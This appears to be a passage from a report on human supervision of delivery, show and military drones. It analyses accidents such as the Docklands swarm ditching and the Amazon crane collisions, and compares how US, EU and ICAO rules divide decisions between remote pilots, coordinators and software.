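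They used the *perceptual cycle model*, in which what people see triggers expectations based on experience, and those expectations guide what they do and where they look next. The Watchkeeper had touched down in a crosswind, but its landing system did not register the contact and aborted the landing. Meanwhile the aircraft drifted off the runway. An alert on the main display reported the abort, but it was easy to miss, and the crew were watching the video.

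The camera had turned to face backwards to protect its lens during landing, and it showed grass that appeared stationary. Air traffic control had just reported a touchdown, so the crew expected the aircraft to be on the ground and treated the image as confirmation. They also knew from landing trials that a Watchkeeper slows much faster on grass than on a runway, and believed they had to cut the engine quickly.

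Four seconds after the automatic abort, the pilot ordered a manual one. Nothing seemed to happen, because the aircraft was already aborting. Two seconds later the pilot cut the engine at 40 feet, and the aircraft glided across a road into a tree.

Five people were in the ground station, and a spare pilot had also called out "engine cut". The extra people helped little because they were relying on the same misleading picture. Somebody assigned to watch only the altitude and climb rate could have contradicted it. Lynch and colleagues inferred the crew's expectations from the official report, with the help of four experts, so their account of the crew's thinking is plausible but not certain.

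If the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would probably have gone around and tried to land again. Lynch and colleagues suggest a more prominent alert, perhaps with a sound, and switching off the video during landing. Another remedy would be to disable the engine-cut button while the aircraft is climbing. But this landing system had just failed to detect the ground, and a lock that also failed to detect it could keep a propeller turning after landing. The lock would need separate evidence, such as altitude and climb rate.

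### 500 drones in too much wind

On 14 July 2023, one pilot launched 500 small drones for a light show at Docklands in Melbourne, and 427 of them ended up in the harbour. The drones flew programmed paths as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding each other. Their wind limit was 8 metres per second. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had a recording of the pilot's screen, from which the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) gives this sequence:

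- *18:17.* The wind at ground level is 7 metres per second. The pilot remarks that it is probably stronger higher up, but nobody measures it again.
- *18:30:15.* The pilot orders the launch. About 20 seconds later, the screen shows a wind of 9.9 metres per second and errors on 85 drones.
- *18:31:11.* The swarm automatically leaves the launch area for the show area, where the wind reaches 18.5 metres per second.
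- *18:31:48.* The pilot orders the drones to hold position. An attempt five seconds earlier failed because he or she had not selected any drones.
- *18:32:30 to 18:32:50.* The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones.

The wind reading was in a corner of the screen, calculated from how far the drones were tilting and how hard their motors were working. Neither the pilot nor the copilot knew it was there. A software update had added it that year, but the company gave no formal training on the update. The software also raised no alarm when the wind passed the limit. Both operators said they would have ended the show if they had noticed.

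The screen showed that drones were out of position, but it gave each drone its own box, in a colour that meant "monitor only". That is reasonable when one drone has drifted a metre, but when 85 drift at once, the supervisor needs a single warning about the whole swarm.

A command to the whole fleet helps only if the aircraft can carry it out safely. Ordering the swarm to hold position was sensible, and the command got through, but the motors were too weak to hold the drones against the wind, and most sank into the water. Recalling the whole swarm would probably have caused many collisions.

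The best opportunity to stop the swarm came earlier, in the roughly 36 seconds between the 9.9 reading and its departure, when the drones were still above the launch area. Software could have kept them there as soon as the wind passed the limit. Instead, the swarm would move on unless the pilot stopped it, so the move was a supervised automatic decision. The company has since added several go/no-go points to the launch, which makes the decision to continue more collaborative.

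The ATSB recommended an active wind alarm, but did not count its absence as a cause of the accident. The crew did not know the wind reading existed, so investigators could not tell whether an alarm would have made them understand it.

Pressure on the pilot also contributed. Moving the show to avoid a boat's mast took up 18 of the last 30 minutes, although someone familiar with the software could have done it in about five. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, and the client and two new executives were waiting. The copilot was supposed to handle such distractions but was out of practice. The copilot was also the company's chief remote pilot, and told the pilot more than once that conditions were suitable. The ATSB noted that the low physical risk to the crew, who were not on board, may have affected their judgement.

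An automatic wind limit might have stopped the launch, because software is not subject to this kind of pressure. But people can override limits. The pilot had already raised the show to 126 metres, knowing that the permitted maximum was 120.

### The second drone to hit the crane

At about 9:49 a.m. on 1 October 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone flew into a crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Nine minutes later, another MK30 hit the same crane. A battery caught fire, but nobody was injured.

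Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from a rooftop twice a day. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent site's copy of the official record, shows that the morning scan at 6:58 found nothing. Workers put up a crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan was not due until about midday. The crane reached roughly 197 feet, and the drone's planned route was at about 200 feet.

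A supervisor could not have learned about the crane from the scan, so on the first flight the drone had to avoid it on its own. The weather was clear and calm. The MK30's perception software is supposed to recognise obstacles, but the official narrative doesn't explain why the drone failed to avoid this one.

The second collision should have been much easier to prevent. The second drone's record, NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), shows that it left the delivery centre at 9:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped. A supervisor who noticed that the first drone had vanished could have held the second one, even without knowing about the crane.

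Neither narrative includes what the remote pilot saw or whether anyone considered a pause. The display may not have made the loss obvious, or the company may have had no rule for it. Amazon paused deliveries in Arizona the next day and said they would resume the day after that, following an internal review (Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*).

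Software could also make this decision by stopping launches on a route whenever contact with a drone ends unexpectedly, until a person has checked what happened. If a site flies 100 deliveries a day, loses contact harmlessly once in 1,000 flights and needs ten minutes for each check, these harmless losses would stop launches for ten minutes every ten days on average.

In two earlier crashes, nobody could have helped once the failure began. Both happened during tests of the MK30 in Oregon in December 2024. The drones' laser sensors mistook rain for the ground, so the drones stopped their propellers more than 200 feet up, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). Without air resistance, a fall from that height (*h*, about 61 metres) takes

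*√(2h ÷ g) = √(2 × 61 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 3.5 seconds*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. NASA's remote pilots needed nearly that long just to click on a prepared manoeuvre. Any human help had to come before the flight. A software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain, so engineers might have found the problem by testing the update on the ground with a hose.

### Sydney, 2026

During a light show at Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026, 89 drones hit the water or the ground. The ATSB (2026) lists its investigation as active and expects to finish it in the last quarter of the year, so the only explanation so far comes from SkyMagic, the company that flew the show. SkyMagic blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency" that made the drones' positions less accurate and triggered automatic landings, and said the crew's reactions were timely and appropriate (Australian Aviation,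 *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*).

If SkyMagic is right, the software worked as its designers intended, but the automatic landing destroyed drones because they were over water. The drones stayed inside the show's safety boundary, so the landing may have protected the audience despite the losses. Investigators will have to establish whether the crew had a better option and enough time to use it.

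### Sorting the failures

| Accident | Time in which a person might have helped | What went wrong | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nogales, 2006 | About 2 minutes, from the engine warning to the loss of contact | Confusing controls, then a wrong intervention | Software that blocks a transfer while the levers disagree |
| West Wales, 2018 | 6 seconds, from the automatic abort to the engine cut | Wrong intervention after a missed alert | A clearer alert, or leaving the aircraft alone |
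| Docklands, 2023 | About 36 seconds, from the 9.9 reading to the swarm's departure | Missing information before launch, late noticing after it | A test drone sent up first, or an automatic hold |
| Oregon tests, 2024 | Under 4 seconds | Automation failed too fast for anyone to help | Testing the software update in rain |
| Tolleson, first drone | Unknown | Missing information, and the drone did not avoid the crane | A later scan, or better obstacle detection |
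| Tolleson, second drone | More than 7 minutes | Late noticing, or no rule for a vanished drone | An automatic hold on launches |

Sydney is missing from the table because investigators have not yet reported on it.

Time alone was clearly not enough. The Nogales crew had two minutes but misunderstood the problem throughout, and the second drone at Tolleson was lost even though there were seven minutes to act. A supervisor also needs the right information and controls that are hard to misuse.

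In three of the suggested remedies, those for Nogales, Docklands and Tolleson, software would stop the next step and a person would decide when to continue. Software can reliably check a known limit every time, and the pause gives the person a chance to find out what is wrong. This approach works best before a launch or a handover, when waiting is safe, unlike at West Wales, where stopping the engine was the mistake.

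### Why the human share ranges from 17 to 83 per cent

A handful of accidents chosen because investigators described them well cannot show how common each failure is, but reviews of military mishaps cover many more. The journalist Charlotte Adams (2005) described a US Air Force study of 221 drone accidents across the armed services between 1994 and 2003, which found human factors in 133 (60.2 per cent). A 2003 Pentagon study put the share involving human error at 17 per cent, and other studies put it between 34 and 51 per cent.

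Part of this disagreement may come from definitions. "Human factors" can include poor training, a bad display or a tired crew, while "human error" may cover only what the operator did. The mix of aircraft also matters, because the share of accidents involving human factors ranged from 21 to 68 per cent among US military types. For most types, mechanical or electrical failures were the more common cause.

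Each type had its own interface and tended to have its own kinds of accident. For example, some drones needed a pilot beside the runway with a hand controller. When a drone flies towards that pilot, its left is the pilot's right, so a pilot who steers by instinct can turn it the wrong way. Automatic landing removes this mistake but makes others possible, as the Watchkeeper crew found. An average across all types would therefore be a poor forecast for a delivery drone whose supervisor rarely steers.

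The share of mishaps attributed to human error can also rise when operators make no more errors than before. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better Predator Operator Training Needed* reported on a talk by Robert Nullmeyer, a research psychologist working with the Air Force. Equipment problems had been the main factor in Predator mishaps between 1997 and 2006, but human error accounted for 83 per cent of more recent ones.

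Suppose that equipment causes 60 accidents and human error causes 40 in a given number of flight hours. If engineers then cut the equipment accidents to eight, the human share rises from 40 to 83 per cent, although human error still causes 40 accidents. Better equipment cannot be the whole explanation for the Predator, because Nullmeyer also said that the mishap rate was rising. But human-error accidents per flight hour are a better measure of whether supervisors are getting worse than the human share of all accidents.

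Some reviews count causes instead of accidents. Lynch and colleagues cite Oncu and Yildiz's review of 68 US military accidents between 2011 and 2014. Unsafe acts made up 38 per cent of the causal factors, and 53 per cent of those acts were errors of judgement or decision, so such errors were about a fifth of all causal factors. This figure can't be compared directly with the 60.2 per cent, because one accident can have many causes.

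### When "human error" is a design fault

The NTSB's statement of probable cause for Nogales begins with the pilot's failure to use the checklist and also cites the instructor's absence. It lists the repeated lockups, the manufacturer's maintenance and the border agency's weak oversight as further factors. A reviewer who has to put the accident in one category will probably choose human error, but an engineer could just as reasonably blame a lever whose function can change from adjusting a camera to shutting down an engine.

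An earlier incident involving the same design is good evidence for the engineer's view. In July 2004, a crew operating a very similar aircraft for the US Coast Guard accidentally cut off the fuel when switching consoles, but restarted the engine.

Attributing an accident to "human error" suggests retraining or removing the pilot, while attributing it to a "confusing lever" suggests changing the console. The choice of category also affects any comparison with full autonomy. A fleet without supervisors would have no console errors, but a redesigned console could prevent many of them and keep the supervisor, so an autonomous fleet should be compared with a well-designed supervised one.

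### The rescues nobody investigates

Events like the Coast Guard crew's restart could show how useful supervisors are. The NTSB mentions the restart in a footnote to its letter about Nogales, where a similar mistake ended in a crash and led to a full investigation.

This selection makes accident files a very poor measure of supervisors. Suppose one group of supervisors faces 100 emergencies and saves 90 aircraft, while another faces 100 and saves 50. Investigators see ten accidents from the first group and 50 from the second, and in every file the supervisor failed to save the aircraft. The files look equally bad, and only a count of the rescues would show that the first group is far better.

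Accident reports also record a few good decisions, and the ATSB recorded those made at the Docklands show only because 427 drones fell into the harbour. The night before the show, the pilot found the wind well above the limit and cut a planned test down to a short hover by ten drones, which avoided flying the full test in unsafe wind. During the show, the copilot switched off the motors of another drone that was flying away, which may have protected somebody on the shore. The pilot also recalled seven others that were still attempting the display.

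Many smaller failures are also never fully investigated. In November 2025, an Amazon drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas. The FAA looked into it, but the NTSB decided not to, according to FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Skipping such incidents is a sensible use of a small agency's time, but they may include cases where a supervisor or the software prevented something worse.

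Near-miss reports can fill part of the gap. Dent (2025), drone programme manager at CHIRP, a confidential British safety-reporting scheme, asks drone pilots to keep reporting human-factors incidents, including those involving software, vision systems, fatigue and stress. Military databases also hold some less serious events. *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) draws on 95 Predator cases that included safety incidents as well as mishaps.

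Voluntary reports are better for finding problems than for measuring how often people solve them. A pilot may report a dramatic recovery but probably won't think of delaying a launch as an incident. Pilots also can't report a rescue they didn't know they had made, and they are unlikely to report a recall that turned out to be unnecessary.

Routine recordings would avoid this problem. The Docklands company's checklist included recording the ground-station screen for every show, and its pilots had flown many shows without cancelling one for wind. If the company kept those recordings, someone could check the ones made since the wind reading was added to see how often the wind passed the limit and what the pilot did next.

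## What aviation rules leave for a human to decide

Investigators usually compare a supervisor's actions with the rules in force at the time. Those rules tend to be precise about who is responsible for a flight and who must be able to intervene, but much vaguer about who makes a particular decision. For example, Zipline's US pilots are legally responsible for collision avoidance, but may have to leave most of it to software.

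Rules still help show which decisions are moving away from pilots, because a regulator must state in writing what it will accept without a pilot's involvement. A law in force shows what operators may do now, though it may rest on assumptions from when drones could do much less. A proposal shows what officials expect to allow, but it may change or never take effect.

### One remote pilot, one drone

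In the US, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations has governed most non-recreational flights by drones under 55 pounds since 2016. It requires a remote pilot in command, who holds an FAA certificate and has final authority over the flight. Someone without a certificate may work the controls only while a remote pilot in command supervises directly and can take over immediately. The drone normally has to stay within sight, and no one may fly more than one at a time.

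These limits suit a person standing in a field with a controller. The pilot can see the drone, the clouds and most approaching aircraft, so the law can reasonably require the pilot to make the decisions. Part 107 also lets a pilot just watch while the drone flies a programmed survey route, as long as the pilot can still direct it.

Operators can ask the FAA to waive the limits. Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, gives the example of a pipeline operator that needs 20 separate waivers to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) and continue its inspections. The FAA cannot use these waivers to authorise paid BVLOS delivery of other people's goods, so the large delivery companies also need air-carrier approvals.

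When the FAA grants a waiver for one person to watch 100 drones, it in effect lets the pilot's job change while leaving the legal role almost unchanged. That person is still the remote pilot in command of every drone, with the same final authority as someone flying a single drone, but in practice can exercise it over only a few at a time.

### A company in place of the pilot

In August 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine low-altitude flights beyond visual line of sight. Congress had given the agency 16 months from the proposal to issue a final rule. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the agency missed that deadline on 7 December 2026, and that the text, under White House review since 10 July, was still there on 8 December. Part 107, its waivers and the air-carrier approvals therefore still apply.

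The proposal covers deliveries, farming, surveying, public safety work and several other uses, at or below 400 feet. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* gives a maximum weight of 1,320 pounds for certain aircraft, including everything they carry, so the rule would also cover aircraft much larger than parcel drones. Smaller, lower-risk operations would need a permit. Larger or riskier ones would need an operating certificate, and the FAA would examine those companies more thoroughly and require them to have a training programme and a formal safety management system.

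Under Part 107, the remote pilot is responsible for the flight. Under Part 108, responsibility would pass to the operator, usually a company. The operator would have to fill two positions, neither of which would require a pilot certificate. An *operations supervisor* would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, and a *flight coordinator* would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary.

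Despite the title, the operations supervisor would not watch individual flights. The flight coordinator is the off-board supervisor, while the operations supervisor resembles the "Responsible Person" named on today's waivers. Pilot Institute quotes the FAA describing the operations supervisor as "directly responsible" for the safety and security of the company's whole fleet, and as the "final authority" on it. US law has long used nearly the same words for the captain of an aircraft, so the proposal would give the captain's authority to a manager who may not be watching when a drone gets into trouble.

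When software makes most decisions, the manager who chooses the software, approves the routes and decides how many coordinators to hire can often prevent more accidents than anyone else. At Tolleson, a rule that stopped launches whenever a drone vanished might have saved the second Amazon drone, and a manager could have introduced it months earlier. But a manager cannot notice that the wind has picked up at one launch site, so the company still needs somebody on duty who can act on it.

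### Five hours with the aircraft

The flight coordinator would need at least five hours of operating experience with the particular make and model, supervised by a qualified coordinator or the operations supervisor. To stay current, they would need another five hours every 12 months.

Five hours is enough for 20 flights of 15 minutes. If each drone needs help once every ten hours in the air, as in an earlier illustration, a trainee overseeing one drone at a time has about a 61 per cent chance of finishing the five hours without any call for help (*e*^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61). Such a trainee would probably know the displays well but have hardly any practice at the part of the job that requires a person.

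The proposal's five hours of experience are a minimum. Companies could require more, and those with an operating certificate would have to run a training programme. Simulator sessions could supply the emergencies that real flights do not. But hours of experience are a better measure of how long somebody has watched normal flights than of whether they can deal with an abnormal one. A requirement to handle, say, 30 simulated failures would fit the job better.

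The proposal would also allow up to 14 hours of duty a day and 50 a week, with at least ten hours of continuous rest in every 24. These limits protect against exhaustion but do little about boredom, which can set in much sooner.

The proposed Part 108 would require stricter checks of coordinators' backgrounds than of their competence. The US Transportation Security Administration would vet them, which could include taking fingerprints and searching criminal records. Officials evidently worry about what a malicious coordinator could do to a fleet. A careless or badly trained coordinator could do some of the same damage, but the proposal relies mainly on the company to prevent that.

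### Who sets the number of drones

According to Pilot Institute, manufacturers would have to state the ratio of aircraft to flight coordinators in their operating instructions. The FAA would also consider, case by case, proposals to fly several drones. Permits would separately limit fleet size. For example, a company with a delivery permit could have up to 100 aircraft, and one with a farming permit up to ten. Operating certificates often have no such limit.

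A ratio in the instructions would make the number of drones per person a property of the aircraft, like its maximum weight. This is a reasonable place to start, because the manufacturer knows best how often its software needs help. But the number also depends on what the coordinator has to do. Wing's pilots coped with 76 simulated drones partly because they rarely had to talk to anyone. Ten of the same drones might be too many for a coordinator on a disaster mission who has to repeat instructions over a busy radio frequency.

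Several delivery companies also have a conflict of interest because they build the drones they fly. Such a company would recommend a ratio of drones to coordinators as the manufacturer, and a higher ratio would save it wages as the operator. The FAA's case-by-case review could correct a ratio that is too high if officials ask for the right evidence. The share of urgent calls that coordinators answer in time would be much better evidence than a workload questionnaire.

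It is also unclear whether every flight would need a coordinator. The FAA fact sheet lists the coordinator as one of two required positions for certificated operators, but Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA's BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance* says that companies would designate coordinators "where needed". If the final rule allows a manufacturer's instructions to set the number of coordinators at zero, a flight could legally take place with nobody assigned to intervene.

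An extremely high ratio of drones to coordinators would have almost the same effect. A coordinator with 1,000 drones in the air could not follow them all, yet the company could truthfully say that a human oversaw every flight. Keeping the position in the rule therefore guarantees little unless the FAA also limits how many drones each coordinator can oversee.

### Commands without a joystick

Part 108 would require what the FAA calls *simplified user interaction*. The aircraft would have to fly stably by itself in normal and abnormal conditions, and the coordinator would give it high-level commands. In its summary of the public comments, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry groups and many operators thought this requirement would effectively rule out traditional pilot-in-the-loop control.

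UPS already uses a similar interface, with four commands and no steering. Such an interface removes several ways of causing a crash, including confusion over a two-function lever like the one at Nogales. Somebody overseeing dozens of drones couldn't hand-fly them all anyway, and would be badly out of practice if they tried to fly one.

Simple commands also leave room for some human judgement. On Cummings's scale, the software would take over the skills, while the coordinator could still use knowledge to decide that a drone should turn back. Choosing a command counts as a collaborative decision when the software supplies the information and waits for the coordinator to choose.

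The coordinator can choose only from the commands that the designers thought of. If a child runs into the garden where a drone is descending, "hold" would probably be enough. But if the drone is losing power over a motorway, "hold" and "land" could both be dangerous, and the coordinator might want to move it 50 metres to one side. A designer could add a command for that, perhaps by letting the coordinator tap a safe spot on a map, but every extra command takes time to learn and gives people another chance to choose the wrong one.

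For inspection work, the loss of manual control may matter more. A pilot examining a damaged bridge often decides where to fly next based on what the camera has just shown. High-level commands such as "move closer to that beam" might eventually work better than a joystick, but somebody would have to develop them. Until then, a pilot may do the job faster by hand.

### The certificate dispute

The FAA began its explanation for dropping the certificate with crewed aircraft, where the pilot is responsible for safety from the flight deck. As drones become more autonomous, the agency argued, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". According to DroneXL (2025), the FAA also argued in the proposal's introduction that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention for safe flight, so requiring a certificate would not suit the operations the agency has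 in mind.

This is the clearest official statement that decisions are moving from people to machines, but it is partly a forecast. FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025), published three months before the proposal, describes a vision for the next decade, and the agency seems to have written Part 108 for the drones it expects as well as those already flying. A company with less capable software might be able to meet the same staffing rules while relying much more on its coordinators.

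People who intervene less often don't necessarily need less training, and Bainbridge thought they might need more. Evidence that drones can handle unusual failures by themselves would support the FAA's reasoning better than the fact that people seldom intervene, because an operation can go for months without needing a person and then need one badly.

Several groups want to keep the remote pilot's role. One of them, the drone company DroneUp, says the new job titles lack the rigour of established ones such as chief pilot. At a minimum, it would rename the flight coordinator a "Remote Operational Control Specialist" and require more thorough training, along the lines of an existing air-carrier standard. The new name alone would change nothing, but the training might address the weakness of a five-hour minimum.

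A counter-proposal in DroneXL (2025) would leave most of Part 108 in place and add a separate pathway for low-risk flights. These flights would always have a certificated remote pilot in command in the loop, steering with an ordinary controller or using simple programmed routes. Supporters compare such routes with an autopilot in a crewed aircraft, and they do not want the simplified interface for these flights.

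The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of flight. A company making thousands of similar deliveries needs software that can work without a pilot's attention, but a surveyor flying one drone over a quarry may have good reasons to keep control, so a single rule would suit one of them badly. Under the counter-proposal, how much a person decides would depend on the type of flight, which fits the experimental evidence better than a general preference for humans or machines.

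Pilots have an economic interest in keeping the certificate requirement, and delivery companies have one in dropping it. The certificate is also limited evidence of competence. Under Part 107, a newcomer must pass a multiple-choice test on subjects such as airspace and weather, but never has to show an examiner that they can fly one drone or supervise 50. A test of judgement during simulated failures would be more relevant than the present exam or five hours of routine flights.

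Apart from showing skill, a certificate gives a pilot a personal reason to refuse an unsafe launch, because the FAA can suspend it. An uncertificated coordinator who refuses may have only the company's goodwill to rely on. Commercial pressure to fly contributed to the Docklands accident. Part 108 could give coordinators similar protection by barring companies from overruling or punishing a coordinator who stops a flight for safety reasons.

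Part 108 would end new BVLOS waivers under Part 107, and industry associations said the proposal gave companies with existing waivers no clear way to move to the new system, DLA Piper reported. The associations asked for a faster route for operators with a good safety record. When the December deadline passed, the main US trade association for uncrewed vehicles was still asking the government to settle the transition, Ryan wrote.

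### Leaving the decision to another pilot

The provision that drew the most comment concerns collisions, and it would move some decisions to a person who is neither on board the drone nor watching it. At present, drones must give way to all crewed aircraft. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice reopening the public consultation, explains that drones under Part 108 would normally have right of way over crewed aircraft. They would still have to give way when the crewed aircraft:

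- broadcasts its position through a system called ADS-B Out or an approved alternative
- is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport
- is in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C)
- is over one of the most densely populated areas, which Pilot Institute describes as those within half a mile of a group of 2,500 or more people.

A crop-spraying plane without a transmitter might therefore have to give way to a parcel drone over farmland. At the closing speed in the earlier head-on example, about 90 metres per second, a pilot who spotted the drone at 400 metres would have less than five seconds to recognise it and turn. The pilot would have the legal duty to avoid the collision but often very little chance of doing so.

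The drone might not detect the plane either. It would automatically detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position, but the proposal requires it to detect other aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. If the flight coordinator's display relies on the same broadcasts, the coordinator will not know about the plane, and adding coordinators would not help. A ground radar like the one UPS uses could help, because it can show the coordinator aircraft that are not broadcasting.

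More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wanted to keep the present rules, which are based on how easily an aircraft can manoeuvre, and to require BVLOS drones to detect every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. Some commenters objected that the technology for this was too expensive and its value unproven. Many others preferred to have crewed aircraft carry transmitters. DroneUp opposes giving drones priority over aircraft without transmitters in uncontrolled airspace, and wants all crewed aircraft to broadcast.

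The FAA considered requiring transmitters below 500 feet but left the requirement out because of the cost and burden. In January 2026 it asked for more information about cheaper devices, including whether they can warn the user when they stop working. Without a warning, a pilot whose transmitter fails could unknowingly lose the right of way just as drones become unable to find the aircraft.

All these options divide the work between the drone's software, equipment in the other aircraft and the other pilot. The drone's supervisor plays little part in any of them, which is consistent with the evidence on reaction times. Whether low-flying pilots should have to buy a transmitter is mainly a question of who should pay to make automatic avoidance work.

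### What Europe calls autonomous

European Union law defines an autonomous drone operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Regulation 2019/947, which has applied since the end of 2020, divides flights by risk. The lowest-risk category, for small drones flown within sight, does not allow autonomous operations. Operators of riskier flights, including deliveries beyond visual line of sight, can seek approval to fly autonomously, but have to show that they have dealt with the risks.

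The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes autonomous flights from *automatic* ones, in which the drone follows programmed instructions and the remote pilot can intervene at any time. Under this guidance, a failed command link or an emergency procedure does not by itself make a flight autonomous. By that standard, a delivery drone that loses contact and picks a field to land in is still on an automatic flight, even though nobody can influence where it lands.

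This way of classifying flights is practical for a regulator, who has to approve an operation before it begins. Any BVLOS drone may lose its link, so counting lost-link flight as autonomous would put nearly all of them in that category. But the official categories can make human control look more complete than it is, because a company could run a fleet that never counts as autonomous while its drones regularly make decisions that no person can change in time.

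EASA has a separate scheme for artificial intelligence, which covers all of aviation. Its 2024 concept paper, the second issue of a series, describes three levels, each with two parts:

| EASA level | What the AI does | Nearest kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps a person take in and analyse information | Collaborative |
| 1B, cognitive assistance | Helps a person choose between actions | Collaborative |
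| 2A, cooperation | Carries out decisions and actions that a person directs | Collaborative or supervised automatic |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts on its share of a common task while a person supervises | Supervised automatic |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a person stepping in mainly after an alert | Supervised automatic if the alert comes early enough, otherwise fully autonomous |
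| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts without human supervision | Fully autonomous |

EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming". At Level 2A, the person and the AI may reach each decision together. At Level 2B, the AI can decide and act automatically while the person supervises and can override it. EASA also expects the person and the AI to share an understanding of the situation and to redistribute tasks as it changes, which requires the software to do considerably more than accept an override.

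A flight coordinator under Part 108 and a person working with a Level 2B system could therefore have much the same job, although the American proposal describes it as a reduced role for the pilot and the European scheme describes it as part of a team. Counting official uses of words like "teaming" and "autonomous" would suggest that Europe is moving towards partnership and the US towards autonomy, even if the same software made the same decisions in both places.

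The levels are also easy to misapply. They describe individual AI functions, so a single drone could use Level 1B software to suggest when to pause deliveries and Level 3B software to choose a landing place after a lost link. Conventional software has no AI level, even when it leaves a person no time to object, as with a fixed rule that releases a parcel line when somebody tugs it. Cummings's warning that engineers design to whatever level they are given applies to these six levels as well as to the ten-level list.

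EASA is addressing the AI levels in order. In November 2025 it proposed detailed guidance on making Level 1 and 2 AI trustworthy. In June 2026 it began to explore Level 3, where the human is remote or absent, in a draft third issue of the concept paper. A regulator would probably start with the easier cases anyway, so the order is weak evidence of how quickly Level 3 systems will arrive. But the draft does show that EASA no longer treats them as too distant to plan for.

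It makes sense to group remote and absent operators together for uncrewed aircraft, because a failed link can make a remote operator absent within a second. Designers of a Level 2 system can assume that a person is available to take over, but drone designers have to plan for when nobody is. A drone meant for teaming therefore still needs some Level 3 behaviour as a backup.

### The international remote pilot

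International rules give the remote pilot the strongest position. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, does not allow an aircraft to fly without a pilot over another country unless that country gives special authorisation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards under the treaty, counts an aircraft as pilotless if its pilot is on the ground, so a remotely piloted cargo plane would need permission from every country on its route.

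ICAO's detailed standards concern *remotely piloted* aircraft, which a person flies from a remote pilot station. Its definition of a remote pilot includes someone who "manipulates the flight controls, as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" allow for automation, so a pilot who only changes the flight plan can still qualify. The operator must designate a licensed remote pilot in command for the flight, who has final authority over the aircraft, much as a captain does on board.

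Part IV of Annex 6, ICAO's first operating standards written specifically for these aircraft, applies from 26 November 2026. It covers international flights, so it has little direct effect on a parcel drone that flies only within Dallas. Each country has to adopt the standards into its own law, and can notify ICAO where its rules differ.

ICAO defines an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow a pilot to intervene in managing the flight, and its main manual on remotely piloted aircraft excludes such aircraft. ICAO needs rules that nearly 200 countries can accept, and keeping a pilot in command lets it apply many existing rules on licences, air traffic control and responsibility with fairly modest changes. The exclusion is not a judgement that autonomous aircraft are unsafe. International law may keep requiring a remote pilot for years after software could manage most flights without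 one.

The difference from Part 108 also reflects the kind of flight. A large cargo aircraft on an international route shares airspace with airliners, and air traffic controllers need somebody who can understand and answer their instructions. A five-kilogram drone at 200 feet rarely deals with a controller. Keeping a pilot for the cargo aircraft and a coordinator for the drone is consistent if the role depends on the work a person has to do.

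### A storm on the route

Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft is in flight when a thunderstorm moves towards its destination. It has ten minutes to divert, and a suitable alternative landing site is nearby. A supervisor would have ample time to take part in this decision, so any limit on their role comes from the rules or the design, not from human reaction times.

Part 107 requires that the remote pilot be able to see the drone, unless a waiver applies. The pilot may notice a storm before the software detects it, and makes the final decision to land, return or continue. Software may recommend a diversion or start one automatically, as long as the pilot can still direct the drone. The rule puts the pilot in command but doesn't specify how much the software contributes to decisions.

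Under Part 108 as proposed, the software could divert the drone and the coordinator could stop or change the diversion, so the decision would be supervised automatic. A company could also design the system to ask the coordinator first, which would make the decision collaborative. The coordinator might select another landing site if the interface offered one, but could not manually fly the drone around the storm. If the diversion went wrong, the FAA would hold the company mainly responsible.

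With a suitable approval, the EU's drone regulation would allow either design for a BVLOS delivery. If the remote pilot had no means of intervening, the company would have to justify the flight as an autonomous operation. EASA's levels would apply only if the weather function used AI. Software that recommended the diversion would be at Level 1B, and software that carried it out under supervision would be at Level 2B.

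On an international cargo flight under ICAO's standards, the remote pilot in command would have final authority over the diversion. The pilot would normally ask air traffic control for a new route, so at least two people and a computer would contribute before the aircraft turned. Ten minutes is enough for that conversation if the radio frequency is not too busy.

| Rules | Status | Who answers for the diversion | Supervisor's part in ordinary conditions |
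|---|---|---|---|
| Part 107 | In force | Remote pilot in command | Decides, or oversees an automatic diversion |
| Part 108 | Proposed | The company, through its operations supervisor | Can intervene with simple commands |
| EU Regulation 2019/947 | In force | Operator and remote pilot, each for their own duties | Can intervene, unless the operator has approval for autonomous flight |
| ICAO standards | In force internationally, through national law | Remote pilot in command and operator | Has final authority, usually in coordination with air traffic control |

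If the storm also breaks the command link, the aircraft has to divert or land by itself under all four sets of rules. Part 108 would require companies to have procedures for this, and Part 107 pilots and international operators also have to plan for it. Rules can require good stored instructions for the aircraft to follow, since the supervisor cannot intervene once the link is lost.

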